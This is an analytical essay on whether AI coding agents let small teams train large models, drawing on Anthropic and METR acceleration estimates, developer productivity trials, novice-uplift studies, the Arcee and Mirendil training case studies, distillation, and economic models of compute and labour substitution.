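According to an Anthropic figure that The Decoder reported in June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company put into production, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but The Decoder notes that the real productivity gain is unclear.

Simple arithmetic shows why. Let c be the share of an engineer's time that used to go into writing code, and s the share of that time that an agent saves. If everything else takes as long as before, the engineer works faster by a factor of

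1 / (1 − cs)

If c is 40% (a figure chosen for illustration) and s is 80%, the factor is about 1.5. The engineer still has to decide what the code should do, wait for experiments and read the results. Reviewing the agent's code also takes time, which would lower the factor.

Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", which according to Infobae means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share was 26% in August, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. According to Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the share was under 1% in February, and the company used its own models to make the ratings. If those models overestimate how independently Claude works, 26% is too high, though a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise.

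The agents do better when Anthropic gives them a problem with a clear measure of success. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment from April in which nine agents worked on an AI safety problem. They closed 97% of a performance gap in a total of 800 hours, for about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Assuming the researchers worked normal weeks, the agents had roughly ten times as many working hours, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents were better per hour. It also isn't typical of Anthropic's work, because people still lead most of the company's research.

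### Has AI doubled the pace at Anthropic?

In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in a private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible.

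METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

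The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make their successors' progress look faster than it was.

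Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guesses AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR's finding is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam is more sceptical about the role of AI. He argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster spending and growth in other inputs explain much of it. Their finding and METR's could both be true, since money can also pay for staff, data and experiments.

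Anthropic's employees think AI helps them far more than the index suggests. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company as much. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions. Trials that measure people's work directly provide better evidence.

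Anthropic staff told METR that most of the acceleration comes from AI assisting researchers, and little from fully autonomous work. This is more evidence that AI multiplies what researchers can do, and Anthropic already employs some of the world's most experienced researchers.

### What an outside team would lack

Before METR published its assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of what it saw, which includes data on headcount and on how much of its progress Anthropic attributes to particular staff. This data could help show whether Anthropic still depends on a few exceptional people, as Davidson's estimate would suggest, or whether agents have made them less important.

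ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who writes that revealing exactly what drives Anthropic's speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, using agents well is itself a scarce skill, and a team could buy access to the same model without getting the same benefit.

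The labs also have better models than their customers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The delay before release matters most to a team trying to match the labs, because a team aiming for a fixed level of capability can wait for the models to come out, if the labs release them at all.

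Above all, a small team would lack the people who use the agents at OpenAI. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including those who manage projects or maintain infrastructure, so its figures cover a range of skills. But even the least experienced can ask a colleague whether an agent's answer makes sense. OpenAI could use its records to learn more about whether agents can replace expertise, by comparing the success rates of recent hires who have never trained a large model with those of researchers who have trained several.

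## Studies of how much AI helps experts and novices

Comparing OpenAI's recent hires with its veterans would still not settle how much AI helps each group, because the two groups presumably get different tasks. A randomized trial can remove that difference by giving everyone, from beginners to experts, the same model-training task, randomly assigning who gets an agent, and testing the finished models. Existing studies each do only part of this.

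Even a clear result could show the gap between novices and experts narrowing by one measure and widening by another. Suppose a novice does 10 units of useful work a day and an expert does 100, and AI triples the novice's output but raises the expert's by half. The expert's lead shrinks from ten times to five times, but grows from 90 units to 120. If a team is aiming for a fixed level of capability, whether 30 units a day is enough to reach it matters more than either gap, but a team aiming for parity has to compete with the expert's 150.

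### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), is now mainly of historical interest because it used AI models from early 2025. It studied 16 developers working on mature projects they had known for five years on average. The developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

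Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before the study, they expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The trial included no novices, and people who know a project this well probably have less to gain from AI than a newcomer would. The developers' mistaken belief about AI's effect is the more lasting finding. If experienced developers can be wrong about whether AI helps or hinders them, surveys like the one OpenAI gave its research staff are weak evidence of how much agents help.

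### Why the second trial went wrong

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

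METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back a few such tasks. Suppose a developer has 80 hours of work on which AI saves 5%, plus one task that AI cuts from 20 hours to two. AI saves 22% of the total time, but if the developer holds back the large task, the trial measures a saving of only 5%.

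METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them less willing to work without AI. Some didn't finish the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to report how long each task had taken. METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but it can't say by how much.

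Some of this may have affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. METR's November pilot on a fine-tuning script avoided the problem by giving everyone an agent.

### More speed than value

Surveys can reach people who would refuse to join a trial. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them in early 2026, and the median answer was that it made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answer was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

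The speedup from AI can exceed the value it adds because people take on extra tasks once AI makes them easy. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart that would once have taken days, even if the project hardly needs it. METR (2026) found a similar problem in records of seven of its staff using Claude Code. AI seemed to make them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for, but METR treats those figures as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

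In the survey, people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. Using agents well may take practice, which would put newcomers at a disadvantage, or people who benefit more from AI may keep using it for longer. The reported gains may also be too high. METR was able to check public work by two of the seven people who made the most extreme claims, and it judged both claims exaggerated.

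### Doubling the output of code at one company

Records of finished code avoid having to ask people to judge their own speed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the main program.

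Active developers went from writing 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to writing 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure, rose 2.31 times. But some of the growth might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. Their main estimate has two parts, a jump on starting to use AI and a gain that grows with use:

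ln(output ratio) = 0.11 + 0.27 = 0.38

This gives a ratio of about 1.46. Two other methods, which compare people only with colleagues who haven't yet started using AI, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows over time. Because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, the size of the effect remains uncertain.

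In the same study, engineers in the lowest grade wrote 27% more pull requests after starting to use AI, senior engineers 42% more, and staff engineers, the grade above senior, 39% more. The differences between these grades were not statistically significant, so the data don't show AI narrowing or widening the gap. Managers gained most, at 86%, perhaps because AI let people who had been writing little code contribute again. Even the engineers in the lowest grade were working professionals, so the study can't show what a novice could do.

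The age of the code mattered more than the engineer's grade. Output rose by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits the 2025 trial, in which developers working on mature projects became slower. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole reason. A small team writing a new training program might benefit more from agents than a lab maintaining a large old one.

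More code also meant more work for reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic reviews took their place. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But people only undo a change if they notice something wrong with it, and SmolLM3's seed bug went unnoticed for two days.

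### From written code to released software

Pull requests are only a step towards a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, through to the release of new software versions. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

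Autocomplete tools, which suggest code as a person types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The closer the measure came to finished software, the smaller the effect:

| Measure | Output with all three kinds of tool, relative to none |
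|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 is low. If code X and human effort H count equally, which is a simplification, the output of a step is

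Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. When X and H are both 1, output is 1. If AI raises X to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. If human effort also falls by half, output with unlimited code is 0.63, less than the full team produced without AI.

A team with few experts is in roughly that position if its members can't do the human steps well. But the formula holds only while people have to do those steps. Agents that could review changes and decide what to release would raise H as well as X, and the limit would change.

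The 30% figure would overstate how much AI tools help if developers tend to adopt them just as they start big projects. To check for this sort of bias, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The number of releases also doesn't measure how good the software is. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of newly launched apps did not. People may not have found the new apps yet, or may not have wanted them.

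Commits increased more for less active developers. This could mean that AI helps weaker developers catch up, but an expert who rarely publishes code would also count as less active.

For a team training a model, the equivalent of a release is a model that does what the team wanted. Thousands of extra lines of training code don't help the team produce one if nobody can tell which version of the data to use.

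### Novices with machine learning tasks

Searches found no randomised trial in which people without machine learning training used agents to train or tune a model, though one may exist. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because such a trial would be the most direct test of whether agents can replace expertise.

The closest studies involve much smaller jobs than training a frontier model. Starkova and Howley (2026), in *CoAutoML*, designed an interface for machine learning novices to build models with a language model's help. *Who's the Leader?* (2025) looks at novices debugging a short program that predicts whether a person has a high income. A program like that trains in seconds, so a beginner can try one repair after another.

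*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2025) studied 36 graduate students with backgrounds ranging from music to computer science. The students cleaned data, explored it, built a simple machine learning model and presented their findings, with help from Google's Gemini. In a timed exercise with about 15 minutes per task, students with more technical experience did better than novices when nobody had AI. With AI, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

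On longer assignments, where everyone could use Gemini, technical experience predicted higher grades, but experience with language models did not. The more experienced students wrote clearer prompts and used Gemini to improve their plans, while novices mostly used it to fix immediate problems. Ma and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't fully close the gap between experienced students and novices. But no group did those assignments without AI, so they can't tell whether it made the gap smaller or larger. The version of Gemini they used was also far weaker than current agents.

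### Novices in a biology laboratory

A larger trial tested novices on work that takes tacit knowledge, though in a very different field. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Over eight weeks in mid-2025, the participants tried to complete a series of tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a goal for each task but no protocol or teacher. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading language models of the time.

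The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five without (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even when they didn't finish.

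The effect may have been small partly because novices can't tell when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials. The group using them requested materials sooner than the other group but chose the right ones about as often. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements and healthy cells better than text can.

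The manual part of this result applies poorly to machine learning, because an agent can write and run training code but can't do lab work by hand. The models tested are also more than a year old, and the participants used them for advice, not as agents.

The finding that novices had trouble with wrong answers applies better to AI training, because someone who can't recognise a misleading loss curve is in much the same position as someone who can't recognise a wrong DNA sequence.

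Specialists were also wrong about which tasks would be hard. They expected growing cells to depend on skills learned from a mentor, but more than half the participants without AI managed it. DNA assembly and virus production were harder than expected. Experts in training language models may similarly misjudge which parts of their work need experience, so their opinions are a poor substitute for testing novices.

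*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) uses biology tasks done on a computer, so it involves no manual work. It compares novices using language models with unaided novices, experts and models working alone. A machine learning trial could use the same four groups. Including agents working alone would show whether the novice improves the result, makes it worse or has no effect.

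### Learning a skill while AI does the work

Novices who start with an agent might become experts through practice, but relying on AI can slow that learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that 52 engineers took part. Those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, while those who wrote the code by hand averaged 67%.

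The AI group was also worse at reading code and debugging, and on average it didn't finish significantly faster. Anthropic ran the trial itself, and a company that sells a coding agent has little commercial reason to publish such a result.

A quiz taken soon after one exercise can't measure what people would know after a year of working with agents. How participants used AI also affected how much they learned, so people who ask for explanations may lose less than those who hand over the whole task. Still, a team has to debug for itself when its agent gets stuck. Hugging Face's engineers used what they had learned from earlier debugging when they trained SmolLM3, but a team that leaves all its debugging to an agent may finish its first model no better prepared to fix problems with its second.

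## Small teams that have trained large models

Arcee AI, a San Francisco start-up with about 30 staff, went from adapting other companies' models to training a large one of its own in about six months, learning mostly by training smaller models first. The resulting model, Trinity Large, was released in January 2026 and has 400 billion parameters, slightly more than the K2 Team's flagship. Cases like this show that a small team can now train a large model, but agents are only one possible reason.

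### Arcee's six months

Arcee began in 2023 by post-training models from companies such as Meta for business customers. Its leaders told Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, that 64 H100 chips had been enough for that work. They decided to train their own models because Meta seemed to be giving up on open models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and many American customers refused to use Chinese ones. In July 2025, Arcee released a 4.5-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch, and immediately began planning one almost ninety times as large.

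Arcee AI first trained Trinity Mini, a model with 26 billion parameters, to find problems while they were still cheap to fix. It then trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens in 33 days, using 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. Thirteen people worked on the model every day. In *Trinity Large*, its account of the project, the company puts the total cost of four models at $20 million, including salaries and data.

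VentureBeat treats the $20 million as the price of the 33-day run alone. That would be about $12 per chip-hour, around four times the H100 price that Rank and colleagues give, so Arcee's description is more plausible. Arcee had raised just under $50 million in total and couldn't afford many failed runs.

The amount of computation was modest. Each layer of Trinity Large contains 256 small sub-networks, and a router sends each token to four of them, so only 13 billion parameters work on any one token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

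6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for OpenAI's o1 is ten times higher but much less certain.

### Ten days of failed runs

Arcee AI says it had "never pretrained anything remotely like this before". Training looked normal for around the first trillion tokens. Then the router began sending too many tokens to some sub-networks and too few to others, and the loss stopped falling.

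According to Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, the team tried a lower learning rate and two smaller changes. Each helped for a while before the failure came back. The team also suspected the rule that balances the load, which came from published work that DeepSeek had used. After each training step, this rule makes a sub-network more or less likely to be chosen, always by the same amount γ:

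adjustment = γ × sign(average load − its load)

A slight imbalance therefore gets as large a correction as a severe one, and the loads can keep swinging back and forth. Arcee's replacement makes small corrections for small imbalances:

adjustment = λ × tanh(2 × (average load − its load) / average load)

Here λ is the largest possible correction, and tanh is nearly proportional to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. A sub-network with twice the average load gets 96% of the largest correction, while one with 1% more than the average load gets 2%. The team also smoothed the corrections over several steps.

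Time was short, so Arcee made this change and five others at once. Training recovered, but the team never ran the experiments that would show which changes mattered. Hugging Face, by contrast, had traced its seed bug by changing one thing at a time. Arcee's approach required less diagnosis, but someone still had to choose six plausible fixes, several of which came from other labs' reports.

One of the team's remedies, a penalty meant to stop the model's output scores from growing too large, had no effect at first because a bug set its strength to zero. Like SmolLM3's seed bug, this bug didn't stop the run. The scores kept rising, so the team turned the penalty on partway through training, at a hundredth of the planned strength because larger values destabilised the model. To notice the problem, someone had to be watching the scores and know that their growth was a bad sign.

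### What Arcee bought and borrowed

The figure of 30 people leaves out much of the labour. Sirovatka and colleagues name 29 contributors from Arcee, 30 from DatologyAI, which prepares training data, and seven from Prime Intellect, which provides compute and training software. The partners' 37 contributors outnumbered Arcee's, though presumably not all of them worked on Trinity full time.

| Need | What Arcee used |
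|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Data that DatologyAI selected or generated, including over 8 trillion synthetic tokens |
| Compute | Clusters that Prime Intellect managed |
| Optimizer | Muon, with public code for running it on many chips |
| Training program | A modified version of TorchTitan, which is open source |
| Load balancing | The published rule that DeepSeek had used, later modified |
| Reinforcement learning | Prime Intellect's open-source software |
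| Long documents | Partly public collections from Hugging Face and others |

DatologyAI made most of the synthetic data by having language models rewrite good web pages, for example as questions and answers. Choosing and mixing data takes a lot of skill, as Hugging Face's trials showed, and Arcee bought that skill from DatologyAI.

Arcee also avoided some experiments by copying others. Lucas Atkins, its chief technology officer, told Interconnects that the team spent about two months choosing its design, and preferred methods that another lab had used or a reputable group had tested. It chose the Muon optimizer partly because Kimi K2 was trained with it, although nobody had compared Muon with the older standard optimizer by training a model of that size with each. The interviewer, Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the research institute Ai2, said that Ai2 would have wanted to run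 tests first.

A team that copies in this way is limited to what others have already made work, and Arcee planned for that. Atkins said that a team that takes six months to build a model can't target the best models available when it starts the design. Arcee's main performance target was the base version of GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model from July 2025.

### How Trinity compared with the frontier

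Arcee first released a lightly post-trained preview, which it compared with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from April 2025. It later released Trinity-Large-Thinking, which reasons at length before answering. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* compares this version with Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from February 2026. All scores are out of 100, and all except possibly PinchBench's are percentages.

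| Test | Trinity preview | Llama 4 Maverick | Trinity Thinking | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 83.4 | 89.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 63.3 | 69.8 | 76.3 | 89.2 |
| PinchBench (agent tasks) | – | – | 91.9 | 93.3 |

The preview also beat Maverick on two other tests, so the two models were roughly level. The Thinking version came close to Opus 4.6 on agent tasks but got more than twice as many of the science questions wrong. It still scored higher on those questions than DeepSeek-R1, which more than a year earlier had scored 71.5%. Arcee had therefore reached a level that a strong open model had already passed, but was still some way from matching Opus 4.6.

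### Whether agents helped Arcee

Arcee has published little about what coding agents did in the project. Sirovatka and colleagues discuss them only as a source of training data. The team recorded agents doing programming tasks and trained Trinity to imitate them. Atkins told Interconnects that he used Claude Code for some of his work, especially when he didn't know how to measure success, but he didn't describe its part in training the model.

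Agents may have reduced the number of engineers Arcee needed by several, or not at all. Purchased data, borrowed methods and years of post-training experience could explain the result without any help from agents. Arcee's success is good evidence that people who already work with language models can learn large-scale pre-training quickly. It doesn't show how often such attempts succeed, because start-ups whose training runs fail have little reason to publish a report.

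### One researcher with agents

A case from October 2026 is much more relevant to agents. 杨 (2026) reports in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, that the American start-up Mirendil pre-trained a coding model with one researcher and a set of AI agents. The work took three and a half months and used less than $10 million of compute.

The project began with an empty code repository and general-purpose libraries such as PyTorch. Mirendil says it used only public data, with no synthetic text or outputs from stronger models. Agents did more than 99% of the coding, experiments and debugging. The researcher chose the direction, checked results and stepped in at key points.

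Mirendil tested the model, Mirendil-Base, on how well it predicted code from seven projects that it hadn't trained on. On average, it came second to Kimi K3 and did better than GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model. If these results are right, one person working with agents trained a model that came close to some of the strongest open models of the day on at least one measure.

The comparison favours Mirendil, though, because its model specialises in code while its rivals also have to handle many other subjects. Agents in PostTrainBench similarly beat some developers' models by training for a single test. Mirendil-Base also had no post-training yet, so its score measures how well it predicts code rather than how well it would work as an assistant. The results are the company's own, and an outside group would need to test the model before anyone relied on them.

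The 99% figure is also easy to misread, because noticing a problem like SmolLM3's takes a person little time but can determine whether a run succeeds. 杨 doesn't give the researcher's background, but someone who can direct a multimillion-dollar training run is unlikely to be a novice. Mirendil expects judgement, compute and data to remain scarce. It still suggests that teams in fields such as chip design or medicine could train their own models without pre-training expertise, but its experiment didn't test this.

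Even so, if agents can multiply one expert's work this much, they could greatly lower the talent barrier without replacing expertise. Suppose 1,000 people in the world could direct such a run. They could staff at most 76 projects at a time if each needed 13 of them, but 1,000 if each needed only one, as long as every project could pay for its chips.

### Meta's trouble with Llama 4

Meta had far more money and chips than Arcee, yet Arcee's preview roughly matched Llama 4 Maverick nine months after Maverick's release. Meta had also planned a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, but Epoch AI cites reports that the company discussed abandoning it for a closed model. Lambert said in the Interconnects interview that by July 2025 people were joking about Llama going away.

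Meta responded to Llama 4's problems with a hiring spree, reportedly offering bonuses of $100 million. Its leaders apparently thought they lacked the right people. But Meta already employed many experienced researchers, and poor management or a bad technical bet could have caused the same problems. Llama 4 shows that money and chips aren't enough, but it doesn't show that a few star researchers would have prevented them.

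Reflection AI, another American start-up, had raised more than $2 billion but had not released its first open model by August 2026, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. It may be attempting a more ambitious model than Arcee's. Still, the amount a company raises is a poor predictor of how soon it will have a model.

### How companies with less compute keep up

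Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies with far smaller budgets than the frontier labs. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI considers three ways such companies could make up for their smaller budgets.

Poorer companies could have better ideas. DeepSeek invented GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that SDPO was designed to beat, and scarce compute pushes companies to find ways to use less of it. But testing ideas also takes compute, and frontier labs can usually pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI therefore doubts that poorer companies innovate faster overall.

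Small teams can also copy published or leaked methods. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Knowing that something is possible helps a team commit to it without worrying that it is a dead end. But MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying evidently leaves them a lot to work out. Frontier labs can also copy from smaller teams, especially from their open models.

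Distillation probably helps followers most. A team sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. DeepSeek trained several smaller models this way on R1's answers. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a 32-billion-parameter copy scored 62.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter copy scored 33.8%. Around 4 billion tokens are enough for distillation, about one four-thousandth of the number used to pre-train Trinity Large.

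Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI cites an estimate that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Arcee used stronger models to write some of its post-training examples, though it doesn't name the models.

Distillation lets a small team get some of the results of expert work without knowing how the experts did it. For example, the team doesn't have to design the reinforcement learning that taught the stronger model to reason. But it still needs a good base model, and it will probably need its own reinforcement learning to develop strong reasoning across many kinds of task. Distilled models can also do better on popular benchmarks than in ordinary use, and the team can't distill models that frontier labs keep private.

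Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation lets a company reach similar broad capabilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. It concludes that poorer companies probably can't fully close a tenfold compute gap, though a major new technique could change that.

### Why a short lag is weak evidence about small teams

Epoch AI has estimated that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and it describes the lag as roughly constant in *Keeping up with the GPTs*. If anyone could follow the frontier that closely, the talent barrier would already be low.

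But most of the developers close behind the frontier are large, skilled organisations. The report on DeepSeek-V3, whose published methods Arcee drew on, has about 200 authors. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is one of China's largest technology companies. Expertise has therefore spread beyond a few American labs, but these organisations have plenty of experts. Arcee is a better example of a small team, and it was further behind the frontier.

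The lag also depends only on the best open model at any time. If nineteen teams fall two years behind and one stays within four months, the measured lag is four months. A better measure of the talent barrier would be the size and experience of the smallest team to come within a year of the frontier, and whether that minimum size is falling over time.

Few small teams have tried to train large models, and the main reason may be a lack of money rather than skill. Mint describes America's open-model industry as small outside Nvidia and the start-ups it backs. A capable team that can't raise $20 million can't show that it could do what Arcee did.

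For some risks, the lag matters even if the talent barrier stays high. Someone who wants a dangerous capability doesn't have to train a model if a skilled company has already released one that has it.

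## Economic models of what stays scarce when expert labour is cheap

Even if agents had made skilled labour free, Arcee would still have needed 2,048 chips for 33 days. How far a small team could then get depends on how well extra labour can make up for missing compute. Economists describe this trade-off with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amount of each input.

### A formula for compute and skill

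Let K be the compute a group has for research and L its skilled labour, whether people or agents supply it. A common formula for research output Y is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The exponent r sets the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues used to describe how easily AI's code can replace human effort:

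elasticity = 1/(1 − r)

The elasticity describes how a group changes its mix of inputs when prices change. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a group with an elasticity of 2 will use about 2% more labour per unit of compute, and one with an elasticity of 0.5 will use about 0.5% more. An elasticity of zero means the inputs are used in a fixed ratio, like one driver per lorry, so a second driver adds nothing. The key threshold is 1, below which a shortage of either input limits output, however much of the other a group has.

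Take a = 0.5 and r = −1, which gives an elasticity of 0.5. The formula then simplifies to

Y = 2KL / (K + L)

A frontier lab with 100 units each of compute and labour produces 100 units of output a year, while a small team with 10 units of compute and one of labour produces about 1.8. If agents give both groups unlimited labour, the team's output rises to 20 and the lab's to 200. The team gains far more proportionally because labour was what it lacked most, and the lab's lead shrinks from 55 times to ten times. More labour can't shrink the lead any further because the lab still has ten times as much compute.

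This is a large improvement for a team aiming at a fixed level of capability. Without agents, the team would have needed 55 years to do as much research as the lab originally did in one. With agents, it needs five. But in those five years the lab does what would once have taken it ten, so the team gets no closer to parity. The numbers are invented, and Y measures research rather than the quality of a finished model, which also depends on the compute for the final training run.

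### When labour can replace compute

A higher elasticity changes the result. In the table, each group has 10,000 units of labour and everything else stays the same. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a).

| Elasticity | Team before agents | Team with agents | Lab with agents | Lab's lead with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 20 | 198 | 9.9 times |
| 1 | 3.2 | 316 | 1,000 | 3.2 times |
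| 2 | 4.3 | 2,661 | 3,025 | 1.1 times |

At an elasticity of 1 or more, labour alone can raise output without limit, so the team can produce more than the lab did before the lab had agents. At exactly 1, the lab keeps about a threefold lead, however much labour both groups have. Above 1, the lead shrinks as labour grows, and the team can come close to matching the lab.

However, the table assumes that both groups have the same number of agents, and agents run on chips. If agents do nearly all the work and each group runs them on its own chips, a lab with ten times the compute also has ten times the labour. In this formula, ten times as much of both inputs gives ten times the output at any elasticity, so the lab keeps its tenfold lead even at an elasticity of 2.

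Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 again and one unit of compute runs enough agents to supply one unit of skilled labour. If we ignore the team's one unit of human labour, the team does best by splitting its compute equally between agents and experiments, and its output is 5 instead of 20. If agents need only a hundredth as much compute for the same work, the team does best by giving them an eleventh of its compute, and output rises to about 16.5.

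### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company always buys the cheapest mix of inputs for the research it wants to do, then

ln(K/L) = elasticity × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

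Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The fitted elasticity was 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute replace each other easily.

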